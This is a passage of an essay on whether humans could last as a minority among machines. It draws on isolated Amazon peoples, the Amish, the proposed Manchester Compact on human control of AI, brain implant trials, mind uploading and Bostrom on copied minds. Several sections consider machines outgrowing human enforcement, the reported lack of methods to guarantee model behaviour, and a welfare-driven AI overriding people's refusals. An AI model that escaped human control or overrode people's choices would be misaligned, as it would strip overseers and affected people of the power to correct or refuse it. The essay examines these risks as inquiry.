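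Logging threatens nearly 65% of the groups, mining more than 40% and drug gangs more than 30%, so many face several dangers at once. Survival warns that more than 90 groups will be wiped out within ten years if these threats continue. This is a campaign group's judgment rather than a measurement, but what has happened to newly contacted peoples makes it believable.

By most estimates, there were at least 350 Panará in central Brazil when a government expedition made peaceful contact with them in 1973, while workers were building a highway through their land. The brothers who led the expedition, Orlando and Cláudio Villas-Bôas, were among Brazil's best-known defenders of Indigenous peoples, but influenza and other infections spread anyway. By 1975 only 79 Panará were alive. They had lost over three-quarters of their people in two years, close to the 80% or more that Survival International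 says is typical for newly contacted groups in the Brazilian Amazon. The government flew the survivors to a reserve far from home. In the 1990s they moved back to a part of their old territory that ranchers and miners had not ruined. They have since grown to more than 500 and won damages from the government in court.

Brazil stopped seeking contact with isolated peoples in 1987, after some of its field agents concluded that contact was killing the people they wanted to help. Officials now look for signs of a group, close the surrounding land to outsiders and monitor it from guard posts and from the air. Survival International says international law also supports avoiding contact, because outsiders need a people's free and informed consent to operate on its land, and people who avoid all contact can't give it.

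These rules fail when nobody enforces them. Gold miners and loggers enter land that is legally closed to them, sometimes with the help of local or national politicians. State-sponsored dams, roads and railways also threaten at least 28 groups in Brazil. Protection can also come too late. For about 26 years, officials guarded some 8,000 hectares of forest in western Brazil for one man, the last survivor of a people whom settlers had killed. The guards helped him live out his life, but his language and customs ended when he died in 2022.

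### Why the Amish do better

A high birth rate helps only if a group is large enough to survive bad luck. An epidemic can destroy a people of a few hundred, whereas the Amish are spread across 33 U.S. states and three Canadian provinces. They founded 43 new settlements in the past year and lost none.

The Amish can also buy land where it is cheap, with deeds that any court will recognize. Their faith alone did not preserve them in Europe, where they began in Switzerland and Alsace in the 1690s. They were scattered there and had trouble settling close together, and their last European congregation merged with the Mennonites in 1937. Isolated peoples can't buy land elsewhere, and loggers want the forest they depend on.

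Legal rights are more useful to people who can assert them. The Amish can hire lawyers and testify, but isolated peoples depend on others to defend their rights. In the eastern Amazon, for example, the Guajajara patrol land they share with uncontacted Awá. The Amish also benefit their neighbors by selling food and furniture and building houses, whereas isolated peoples sell nothing, so a mining company has no business reason to want them there.

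Sympathy is harder to compare, because plenty of people far from the Amazon care about the groups who live there. But accommodating the Amish meant that Wisconsin gave up only a year or two of schooling for a small number of children, while protecting isolated peoples means leaving gold and timber where they are. How much the majority has to give up may explain more of the difference than how sympathetic it is.

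### What humans would have among machines

Humans start with advantages the Amish never had. There are eight billion of them around the world, and for now they own the land and write the laws. But they couldn't rely on birth rates, because women worldwide have a little over two children on average, while software can copy itself in minutes. It would matter more that their children stayed in the community. The Amish achieve this by keeping adolescents close to home, but the unmodified minority in Kurzweil's forecast for 2099 would have to do it while nearly everyone else had merged with machines.

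People may stop being useful to machines, as working horses mostly stopped being useful to people. They would then have to rely more on the machines' sympathy, and much would again depend on how much the machines had to give up. Feeding people might take very few resources, but leaving them land and energy could take many more.

The remaining option is law. Joy's essay quotes Moravec's view that the main human task of this century will be "ensuring continued cooperation from the robot industries," with laws requiring them to be "nice." In Wisconsin and Brazil, the stronger society makes the promise, and its own courts and police are supposed to enforce it. Moravec instead wanted humans to write the rules before they became the weaker side, and those rules would have to hold afterward.

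Governments are now discussing a related idea. In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI able to improve itself "has come a lot closer in recent months," according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He wants states to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain says it will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

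- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The Compact is still only a proposal. Britain wants international agreement before it passes its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The obstacles include American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies, according to a Politico report relayed by the Greek news site Enikos in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026). Unlike *Yoder* or a no-contact rule, the Compact is meant to stop humans from becoming the weaker side, and none of its four guardrails sets out what machines would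 owe people if that happened.

### Whether a guarantee could last

A guarantee lasts only while someone can enforce it. The United States promised the Black Hills to the Lakota in an 1868 treaty, but an army expedition found gold there in 1874, and Congress took the land in 1877. In 1980 the Supreme Court awarded the Sioux nations, who include the Lakota, more than $100 million, which they have refused because they want the land. The Lakota had to rely on the stronger side's own court to rule that the promise had been broken, and the ruling came a century late. If machines ever became stronger than every human army and police force, people might similarly have to rely on the machines' sense of justice.

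One reply is that people can train machines to value the guarantee, whereas the Lakota had no say in what gold prospectors valued. Machines that valued it would keep it without being policed. This would give humans an advantage over earlier minorities, but nobody yet knows how to secure it. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, told Burnham there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model always behaves as its developers want. The value would also have to survive as machines designed their successors, and machines without it would have to stay too weak to overrule the rest.

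The machines' training might not have to be perfect if people had other protections. American majorities have often treated minorities badly, yet the Amish have prospered because they don't depend on goodwill alone. When New York withdrew its religious exemption from school vaccine requirements, the Amish still had their farms and churches.

However, machines that cared about people might not leave them alone. Survival International says missionaries are targeting more than one in six uncontacted groups in the name of salvation, although earlier missions spread deadly epidemics. A machine devoted to human welfare might be just as persistent, and might cure people's grief or correct their religion without asking. To protect a way of life, it would have to accept a refusal even when it thought the refusal was a mistake. Brazil's agents learned to accept refusal only after decades of well-meant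 expeditions had killed many of the people they were trying to help.

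## Brain implants: how far people have merged with machines

Legal guarantees for humans matter most if people and machines remain separate groups. Kurzweil expected them to merge, and brain implants are the closest thing to that today. In the best trials so far, paralyzed people speak through a computer at about a third of normal speed, but no trial has made anyone more intelligent.

### How a brain-computer interface works

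When someone tries to speak, nerve cells in the part of the brain that controls the lips, tongue and throat fire in patterns that vary by sound. They still do this after disease has cut them off from the muscles. Electrodes detect the firing as tiny changes in voltage, and software trained on recordings from that person's brain converts the signals into what they were trying to say.

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind at the University of California, Davis. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes, each 1.5 millimeters long, in the speech area of the brain of a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyzes the body. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates which speech sound he is trying to make. A language model then picks the likeliest words from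 a vocabulary of more than 125,000. If the sounds fit both "ice cream" and "I scream," it chooses whichever suits the rest of the sentence. The words appear on a screen, and a synthesizer can read them aloud in an imitation of the voice he had before his illness. Other decoders move a cursor and click when he imagines moving his right hand.

Electrodes can also send signals into the nervous system. Cochlear implants, which more than a million people have received, stimulate the hearing nerve. In deep brain stimulation, a wire delivers regular pulses to a small region far below the brain's surface, most often to control the tremor and stiffness of Parkinson's disease. Each electrode excites many cells at once, so the effects are crude. Stimulation can produce a flash of light, a tingle in a finger or a change of mood, but nobody knows how to use it to convey a fact or an idea.

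### The trials of 2025 and 2026

The man in the Davis trial used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years. He produced about 183,000 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute, compared with about six on the head-operated mouse he had used before. He kept a full-time job and talked with his family and friends. By his own strict ratings, 53% of the sentences came out exactly right, he corrected another 13%, 26% were mostly right and 8% were wrong. When he repeated sentences from a screen, more than 99% of the words were correct. But a carer had to spend about 20 minutes each day connecting him to a cart of computers by wires that pass through his scalp, and he couldn't use the system away from home.

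Text also leaves out tone of voice, which conveys much of what people feel. In November 2026, The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* reported that the Davis researchers had turned a 46-year-old man's brain signals directly into intelligible speech. A 58-year-old woman, a trained singer who had lost her voice to ALS, was able to sing a scale.

At Stanford, Erin Kunz and colleagues reported in 2025 that they had decoded imagined speech, which tires people less than trying to move their mouths. They tested four people and got up to 74% of the words right. When participants silently counted shapes on a screen, the decoder sometimes picked up the numbers, although nobody had asked them to say any. The researchers therefore added a password that keeps the decoder off until the user thinks "chitty chitty bang bang."

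Chinese teams are advancing quickly too. Inside BCI's *Shanghai team uses a second, tone-reading brain implant to decode Mandarin speech* (2026) describes a woman with ALS, surnamed Li, whose husband could understand only about a fifth of what she said. In September 2026 she received two implants, one to read the signals that move her mouth and one to read the tones that distinguish Mandarin words. The system decodes about 80 characters a minute (very roughly 50 English words) with more than 95% accuracy when she tries to speak aloud, and about 110 a minute with more than 90% accuracy when she recites the words silently. StairMed, which makes her implants, has carried out 42 long-term implantations. Another Shanghai company, NeuroXess, has reached 300 characters a minute in a patient with epilepsy.

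Implants that are safer to put in usually pick up a weaker signal. Beinao-1, a Beijing device whose electrodes sit outside the brain's tough outer membrane, decoded a limited set of words with 52% accuracy in 2025. The American company Synchron avoids opening the skull by threading its electrodes through a blood vessel. In its US trial of six people, the device caused no deaths or lasting disability in the first year, but participants used it to select items on a screen, not to speak.

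Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded, has put brain implants in more than 30 people. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the US Food and Drug Administration gave the company permission in November 2026 for a pivotal trial, the late-stage kind that can support an application to sell a device. In 2024, most of the electrode threads in the first person to receive Neuralink's implant, Noland Arbaugh, slipped out of place within weeks of surgery. Engineers restored his control of the computer cursor by changing the software.

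The longest safety record comes from BrainGate, the research program that includes the Davis trial. In 2023, Daniel Rubin and colleagues reviewed 14 people who had received its implants since 2004. They found 68 problems related to the device, most commonly skin irritation around the connector. Six were serious, but none was a brain infection or caused lasting disability. These results are reassuring for someone who can't speak, but a healthy person would want a lower risk.

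### Restored abilities and added ones

All of these implants replace something that illness or injury took away. The studies listed in Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* are for people with paralysis, severe speech impairment or severe vision loss, and none offers a healthy person a new ability. The Davis cursor carried 2.9 bits a second (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people using an ordinary mouse managed about 5. The two tests differed, but a healthy volunteer would probably control a cursor more slowly with the implant than with a mouse, and would need brain surgery to get it.

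Memory research has come closest to adding an ability. In 2018, Robert Hampson and colleagues recorded the patterns in eight people's brains as they memorized images correctly, then stimulated the same area with those patterns. The participants' performance on memory tests improved by about a third. But all eight had epilepsy, which often harms memory, and doctors had already implanted the electrodes to study their seizures. Nobody has shown that the method would help people with healthy memories, and remembering more images is far less than the millionfold gain in intelligence that Kurzweil expects.

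Even so, the trials support part of Kurzweil's answer to Joy, because electronics inside the brain have helped people keep their bonds with others. In September 2026, the company Paradromics announced that its first participant, a Michigan woman with motor neuron disease, had talked with her grandchildren by phone through a fully implanted device. But these people have small devices attached to otherwise ordinary brains, so we can't tell from their experience what would happen to someone whose artificial parts did most of the thinking.

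### Ten bits a second

Musk founded Neuralink partly because he thinks speech and typing are too slow for people to keep up with AI. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, quote him as saying that "we have a bandwidth problem." They think he has misidentified the bottleneck, because they estimate that human behavior conveys only about 10 bits a second, whether through speech, typing or any other action.

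Meister told The Transmitter that the measure is the number of binary decisions a person can make in a second. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit (after "th," a reader can usually guess the next letter), so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. The man in the Davis trial, at 56 words a minute, communicated at a little under 5 bits a second.

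At 10 bits a second, a book of 600,000 characters takes nearly 17 hours. At its highest setting, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 produces 103 tokens (short chunks of text) a second after a wait of nearly four minutes, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. A token of English is about four characters, so the model would take about 28 minutes to produce the book, including the wait. A company can also run thousands of copies of the model at once.

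The estimate of 10 bits a second is rounded. The activities Zheng and Meister list range from about 5 bits a second for memorizing binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognizing objects. Most adults would read the book in about eight hours, twice as fast as the typist. But even at 50 bits a second, a person would be about eight times slower than one copy of the model.

Blindfolded Rubik's cube competitions provide the best evidence that slow hands are not the bottleneck. A competitor studies the cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. In one record attempt of 12.78 seconds, the competitor spent about 5.5 seconds looking. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so the competitor took in about 65 bits, or 12 bits a second, with very little movement. Competitors usually spend about as long looking as solving, whereas solving would take far longer if hands were the bottleneck.

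Not all neuroscientists accept the figure as a measure of everything the nervous system does. Britton Sauerbrei of Case Western Reserve University told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious signals people use to stand and walk would give "a vastly higher bit rate." For conscious tasks, though, he found the argument "pretty airtight."

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains why adding electrodes might bring diminishing returns. More electrodes record brain activity more clearly, which reduces errors and greatly helps patients. But a person still has to form an intention and accept the decoded words as their own. A brain prepares many words and movements that it never carries out, so a decoder that transmitted them all would be faster but would no longer express what the person meant. The numbers that Stanford's decoder picked up are a small example.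 Jiang also notes that all existing measurements come from people acting through ordinary bodies, so a faster inner stream of thought remains possible.

Matt Angle of Paradromics, which is developing high-capacity implants, raises a different objection. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he imagines a game in which a player shoots at the left basket when shown a picture of a cat and the right one when shown a dog. Each choice carries one bit, but the fun comes from the pictures, the throw and the feel of the ball. A hug likewise communicates very little information by Zheng and Meister's measure, which doesn't capture how it feels to be hugged.

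### Whether machines could do the thinking

Kurzweil's defenders have a good reply to the argument from speed, which is that a person doesn't need to think faster if a computer does the thinking. An architect can use a few dozen bits to ask for a house with more light in the kitchen, and the machine can work through thousands of plans. On this view, 10 bits a second is plenty for someone who only has to choose goals.

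But the person also has to check the results. An hour of Claude's output at the speed above would take about 20 hours to read. To keep up, the person would have to rely on summaries and trust the machine to choose what goes in them. That is close to the dependence on machine decisions that Kaczynski described, and it is more like having a very capable employee than having a larger mind.

Kurzweil imagined a closer merger, in which nanobots would add connections among the brain's own cells. The two halves of a human brain exchange signals through about 200 million nerve fibers, and most people experience themselves as one mind. If the halves could exchange only 10 bits a second, they might behave more like two people talking on the telephone. A true merger may therefore need far more connections than the roughly one thousand electrodes in Neuralink's implant, even if a person's speech and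 actions stay slow. Zheng and Meister say they can't explain why conscious thought is so slow, so nobody knows whether extra circuits inside the brain would speed it up.

### People who feel changed by stimulation

The speech implants only read signals from the brain. Merging with a machine would also require sending signals into it, and the best evidence on how that affects a person comes from deep brain stimulation, which well over 100,000 people have received. It eases movement for most patients with Parkinson's disease, but some also feel that they have become someone else.

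In a 2006 study, Michael Schüpbach and colleagues interviewed 29 French patients before and after surgery. The patients' movement improved, but 19 of them said they felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves, and many had trouble in their marriages. Frédéric Gilbert and colleagues interviewed 17 Parkinson's patients for their 2017 paper *I Miss Being Me*, and some described a similar estrangement. Catharine Lewis and colleagues found a lower rate in 2015. Six of their 27 patients noticed a change in their own personality, while 10 of 23 caregivers noticed one in the patient. This gap suggests that patients may not be the best judges of how they have changed.

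These numbers are too small to show how common the problem is, and they don't prove that the current caused it. Parkinson's disease can alter personality by itself. Doctors usually reduce medication after surgery, which can leave patients apathetic. Someone who has organized a marriage around an illness may also find sudden recovery hard to adjust to. Gilbert himself later argued, with John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen, that ethicists had exaggerated the claim by citing one another's theoretical papers and a handful of cases. However, when Sanneke de Haan and colleagues interviewed 18 people whose stimulators treated severe obsessive-compulsive disorder, some felt more like themselves once the compulsions had eased.

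Severe changes are rare, but individual cases leave little doubt that stimulation can alter a person's feelings and judgment. In 2004, Dutch doctors described a man with Parkinson's disease who became manic and ran up debts when his stimulator was on. With it off, he was calm and reasonable but could not get out of bed. The doctors asked him to choose while it was off, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital. Kurzweil expected people to use implants to enrich their emotional lives, but this man could not regain his movement without becoming manic.

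### When the maker fails

People with implants also depend on the company that supports them. Second Sight, a California company, sold retinal implants that gave more than 350 blind people a crude form of vision. It stopped supporting them around 2020 as it ran short of money, and people whose devices failed could no longer get repairs. Zheng and Meister cite such patients as evidence that the approach was a mistake, and write that all of them remain legally blind. A newer retinal implant, PRIMA, has done better. In a European trial reported in 2025, 26 of the 32 people who completed a year with it could read noticeably more of an eye chart. PRIMA's original maker had also run out of money, but another company bought the technology.

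Rita Leggett, an Australian with severe epilepsy, came closer than most people to the merger Kurzweil describes. She joined a trial of an implant that warned her when a seizure was likely, so that she could take medicine in time. She told Gilbert's team that she and the device had become one, and that it gave her the confidence to do things she had avoided. The maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money. She and her husband tried to buy the device, but surgeons removed it, and she grieved for it long afterward. For her, the estrangement came when she lost the device. If it had been doing part of her reasoning, losing it might have harmed her much more.

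### Kurzweil's dates for implants

Kurzweil's 1999 forecast for brain implants was for 2029, about three years from now. Implants can now decode speech well, but the direct pathways he expected are far from perfect, and implants for reasoning do not exist. He later forecast that tiny devices would link brains to the cloud in the 2030s, which could still happen. That would require a way to reach billions of cells without surgery, such as the inhaled nanoparticles his new employer is developing.

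The technology would also take time to spread. People with implants that decode speech or movement probably number in the low hundreds. If there are 200 and the number doubles every year, about 100 million people, roughly 1% of humanity, will have one in 2045, the year Kurzweil predicts for the merger. A device that needed no surgery could spread much faster, as smartphones did.

### Whether using AI on a phone counts as merging

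Some philosophers would say that people can merge with machines without implants. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while a woman named Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it does for him what memory does for Inga, and that it makes no difference that the information is stored outside his head.

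Clark and Chalmers limit which useful objects count as part of the mind. Otto always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily and trusts the entries without checking them. He also wrote them down because he had already accepted them, although Clark and Chalmers are less sure that this last condition is necessary. An AI on a phone meets the first two conditions for many people. It does worse on trust, since models make mistakes and careful users check their answers. It usually fails the last condition, because people mostly ask for things they don't yet know. An AI that stored someone's appointments would be fairly similar to Otto's notebook, while one that drafted a letter of condolence would be more like a friend who was good at writing.

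The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that being closely connected to something doesn't make it part of you. A gardener may depend on a spade all day, but the spade isn't part of the gardener's arm. Clark and Chalmers can answer that the notebook plays the same role in Otto's actions as a memory would, whereas a spade does nothing that memory does. Their argument is plausible for a notebook that only Otto writes in, but it is harder to apply to a chatbot that serves millions of other people and that its maker can alter overnight.

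Even if a phone extends the mind, that kind of merger does little to protect people from becoming a weak minority. Kurzweil's answer to Joy works only if people and machine intelligence can't be separated, but an employer can already use the same AI a worker has on their phone without hiring the worker.

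## Minds copied into computers: would human feeling last there?

Danny Hillis, who told Joy that people would get used to merging with machines, was willing to give up his body. Joy had read his remark in Kurzweil's book: "if I can be 200 with a body of silicon, I'll take it." Joy doubted that the 200-year-old would still be Hillis, or would be human at all. These doubts are separate, because a copy could be human without being Hillis, as a twin brother would be. The copy could also talk exactly like Hillis and feel nothing, as Searle objected in the hotel bar.

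A brain implant works alongside a living brain, while uploading would replace the brain. Nobody has uploaded even a fly's brain, but researchers now have a rough working model of one.

### How uploading would work

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) describes how neuroscientists work on emulating animal brains. Uploading a person would take much the same steps.

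1. Preserve and scan the brain. Researchers record how its nerve cells respond while the animal is alive. After it dies, they fix the brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometers thick, and photograph every slice with an electron microscope.
2. Map the connections. Software follows each cell from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. This produces a connectome, a diagram of which cells connect to which.
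3. Model the cells. Programmers write equations for each one. In a simple version, a cell adds up the signals it receives, gradually leaks charge, and fires when the total passes a threshold.
4. Run the model. A computer works through the equations moment by moment, takes in signals from a real or simulated body, and turns the model's output into movement.

The scan destroys the brain, so a person would have to die before or during it. An electron microscope shows where two cells meet but little about the chemicals that pass between them, and nobody can yet reliably work out how a cell behaves from its shape and connections. Recordings of the living brain provide some of the missing information, but no existing method captures every cell of an animal's brain as it fires.

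Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation, which behaves like the original because the same processes go on inside it, from a simulation, which only has to produce the same behavior. Only an emulation would count as an upload. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either find the memory or report that it had none.

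### From fruit flies to people

In 2024 the international FlyWire project published the complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues used the map to build a model of the brain with very simple simulated cells. The model reproduced parts of the circuits for feeding and grooming.

Shiu and others then gave the model a virtual body. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a fly with 87 joints that follows taste cues toward slices of virtual banana, stops to clean its antennae when simulated dust settles on them, then eats. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes sensory signals to the brain model and commands back to the body.

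The brain model does less than the video suggests. Separate software, trained to imitate real flies, moves the legs. The brain model mostly steers that software through a handful of neurons, while a real fly has more than a thousand that carry commands to the body. What the simulated fly sees hardly affects what it does. It can't learn, and it largely lacks hormones and states such as hunger and arousal, which change how a real fly responds to the same taste. Those states are the closest thing a fly has to moods, so the model largely leaves out what matters most to Joy's question.

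A larger map followed in September 2026. Januszewski and Jain (2026) report in *A connectomics milestone* that the map, which took a decade to make, covers more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections in the brain and nerve cord of a male fly. With maps of both sexes, researchers can begin to see how one fly's wiring differs from another's. Uploading a person would depend on capturing such differences.

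Researchers have simulated more of the mouse brain than they have mapped. In November 2025, a Japanese and American team ran a model of the whole mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku, with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion connections across 86 regions, according to the University of Electro-Communications (2025). The computer took up to 32 seconds to simulate each second of brain activity, GeekWire reports. The model can't rewire itself, so it can't form memories as a mouse does. It also has no neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that affect mood and alertness. The team built it from databases that pool many animals, so it represents mice in general rather than any one mouse.

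A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as the fly brain that FlyWire mapped. The largest piece of human brain mapped in comparable detail is a cubic millimeter, or 0.00007% of the whole, according to the online summary *State of Brain Emulation 2025*. The cost of mapping has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm to about $100 for young zebrafish. At that price, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The fact sheet *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would lower the total to $86 billion. Running the model would take around 10^19 calculations a second, about 500 times Kurzweil's estimate for the brain, but Zanichelli and colleagues consider the shortage of data a bigger obstacle than the hardware.

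The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts full emulations of a fly and a young zebrafish three to eight years away, and a human emulation probably a few decades away. These estimates come from people in the field, and Shiu, who helped write the 2025 report, owns shares in Eon Systems. AI could speed up the work, since it already does most of the tracing.

Some teams are trying a less demanding approach. In November 2026, Stanford announced a plan to train a "digital twin" of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes doubts about whether it would be feasible or useful. University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain* describes a twin that would combine detailed maps of small areas, statistical estimates for the rest, and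 MRI scans of the whole brain. Such a twin might be good enough for testing drugs, but it would not preserve a person, because someone's memories depend on their own connections, which averages cannot replace.

### Whether a copy would be conscious

Searle's best-known argument, from 1980, concerns a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with a rulebook that tells him which Chinese characters to send out in reply to the ones that come in. People outside think they are talking to a Chinese speaker, but the man understands nothing, and Searle concluded that following a program isn't enough for understanding. Critics asked about a program that copied a Chinese speaker's brain cell by cell. Searle replied by imagining the man operating a system of water pipes, with a valve for every connection in that brain. The man follows the program and the right answers come out, but Searle argued that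 neither he nor the pipes understand Chinese. In his view, a computer can model a brain without producing understanding, just as it can model a rainstorm without making anyone wet.

John Searle thought an artificial brain might be conscious if it reproduced the physical powers by which real brains produce consciousness, but he denied that running a program could do this. His opponents answer that some things do carry over into a simulation, since a simulated calculator really adds even though a simulated storm isn't wet. The two sides disagree about whether feeling would carry over too.

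The Australian philosopher David Chalmers argued for the second view in a 1995 paper, *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. Suppose that surgeons replace one of your neurons with a chip that responds to every signal exactly as the neuron did. The rest of your brain receives the same signals, so you behave as before. The surgeons then replace the other neurons one by one until your whole brain is silicon. If that brain feels nothing, your experience must have ended during the replacement. It might have ended all at once, but then replacing a single neuron would have taken you from a full inner life to none. Or it might have faded, so that halfway through you saw a washed-out pink and sincerely insisted that it was bright red, though nothing was wrong with your reasoning. Chalmers thinks it much more plausible that your experience would not change.

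Searle had described a similar operation in 1992. He thought you might go blind and hear your own voice saying, outside your control, that you could see. But if the chips pass on exactly the same signals, nothing changes in your brain that could underlie the thought "I'm going blind."

Chalmers's weakest point is his claim that a rational person couldn't be so wrong about their own experience. Some people who lose their sight through brain damage insist that they can still see. Chalmers can reply that their brains no longer work normally, while the brain full of chips still does. The neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch object on different grounds. On their theory, consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system affect one another, so an ordinary computer would have almost none, even if it ran a perfect copy of a brain.

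The American philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed an experiment in which doctors replace part of someone's brain with a chip and ask whether any experience has gone missing. If the patient noticed a loss, that would be strong evidence that the chip had failed to preserve experience, but noticing no loss would prove much less, because a chip that passed on all the right signals would produce the same answer whether or not the experience was still there.

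This uncertainty is a good reason not to upload everybody. If Searle is right, the copies could go on praying and saying they loved each other without feeling anything, and none of them would report that anything was missing. As long as some biological people remained, somebody would still feel love.

### Whether the copy would be you

The British philosopher Derek Parfit approached this question with a thought experiment in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). You step into a booth on Earth, where a scanner destroys your body and records the state of every cell. A machine on Mars then builds an exact replica out of new matter. The replica remembers stepping into the booth and believes it has travelled safely to Mars.

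Parfit then changes the story so that a newer scanner seems to leave you unharmed, and you talk to your replica by video. You learn that the machine has damaged your heart and you will die within days. The replica promises to love your wife, bring up your children and finish your book. Most people feel this would be little comfort, because they are about to die and somebody else is going to live with their family. Yet the replica is exactly the same as in the first story, where it seemed to be you.

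Parfit concluded that people are wrong to treat identity as what matters in survival. The replica can't be identical with you while you are both alive, because one person can't be two people. But it has your memories, character and plans, and Parfit thought that having such a successor was about as good as ordinary survival. Uploading raises the same difficulty even if the scan destroys the original, because a computer can run the same file twice. If two copies of Hillis woke up on Monday, each would have an equal claim to be him, and by Friday they would have different memories.

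In *Artificial You* (2019), Schneider disputes Kurzweil's view that a person is a pattern of information, which would survive a change of hardware. She argues that a person must be more than a pattern, because a pattern can be in two places at once and a person can't. She suggests that staying alive also requires a continuous path through space and time. An upload has no such path, since the brain stays where it is while information travels to the computer. She has a similar worry about merging with machines. Each enhancement might replace some of your memories and habits of thought, and at some point the original person would be gone. Nobody knows where that point lies, so she advises against taking the risk.

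Gradual replacement of the kind Chalmers describes would partly answer her, because it keeps a continuous path. Parfit's followers would add that even if she has shown that the copy isn't you, she hasn't shown that anything worth caring about has been lost. In a 2020 survey by Chalmers and David Bourget, a little over half of the philosophers who answered thought that uploading would be death, and a little over a quarter thought that the person would survive.

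Whether a copy is the same person as the original is decisive for Hillis, but it matters much less for the survival of human nature. Love and religion pass from parents to children, who are different people, and they could pass to copies in the same way. If the copies were different people, though, they would be humanity's heirs, and anyone who bought an upload to escape death would have been cheated.

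### Feeling without a body

A frightened person's heart pounds and their stomach tightens. In the 1880s, the psychologist William James proposed that fear largely consists of sensing those changes. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who has developed the idea since the 1990s, thinks that feelings are how a brain perceives the state of its body, and that they evolved to keep the body alive. Hunger, for instance, makes an animal look for food before it weakens. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, similarly traces emotion to the way the brain constantly predicts and controls things like heart rate and blood sugar. If they are right, a brain without a body would have nothing to regulate and might have very little to feel.

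People with spinal injuries provide some evidence, because their brains receive less information from their bodies. In 1966 George Hohmann, a psychologist who was himself paralyzed, reported on 25 men with spinal injuries. Many said that their fear and anger had become weaker, especially if the injury was high in the spine. But in 1988 Kathleen Chwalisz and colleagues found that people with spinal injuries still had intense emotions. Their brains still receive signals from hormones, the face and the vagus nerve, which connects the brain to the heart and gut without passing through the spine. So people can lose some of the body's signals and keep much of their emotional life, but nobody has survived losing all of them and reported the effect.

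Defenders of uploading reply that engineers can simulate a body too, and that a virtual person could have a heartbeat. A virtual fly already has legs and a mouth. Zanichelli and colleagues list hormones and other body-wide signals among the things an emulation must include.

Copying the body's nerves as well as the brain would be a bigger job than scanning a head. A map published in June 2026 shows that a fly's nervous system consists partly of local circuits in the body that work together to coordinate behavior, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*. The human gut alone contains more than 100 million nerve cells.

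Seth would still object that a simulated body isn't alive, because the computer keeps running even if the body's blood sugar falls to zero. One reply is that a brain never touches food either and detects blood sugar only through signals, so identical signals should make a copy report hunger just as the person did. Simulating a stomach doesn't help to answer whether the copy would really feel hungry, which is Searle's question again.

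Even with a perfect simulated body, a copied person could switch off hunger, then back pain, then jealousy and grief, and each change would look like a cure. But grief is part of being attached to someone, and a person who could easily delete it might not love others in the same way. Bodies also make people need one another, because someone has to feed babies, nurse the sick and help the old. Copies that never fell ill or grew up would have fewer reasons to rely on anyone, so their social life could weaken even if they kept their full capacity for feeling.

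### Bostrom and Hanson on copied minds

All of this applies to new copies. Joy expected silicon people to evolve away from humanity later, and in his 2004 paper *The Future of Human Evolution*, Nick Bostrom explained how that might happen. Copied minds could multiply as fast as someone could pay for computers, so the most productive kinds would soon outnumber the rest.

Bostrom thought this could go wrong in two ways. Minds might hand over one mental task after another to specialized software they bought because it did the job better, until the most successful systems no longer contained anything conscious. Or minds might stay conscious and do nothing but work. Humor, love, dancing and art take time and energy. They probably helped our ancestors by showing health and intelligence to mates and allies, but a copied mind could prove its abilities with a test result or by letting an inspector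 read its code. If play no longer gave minds an advantage, those that only worked would outcompete those that played.

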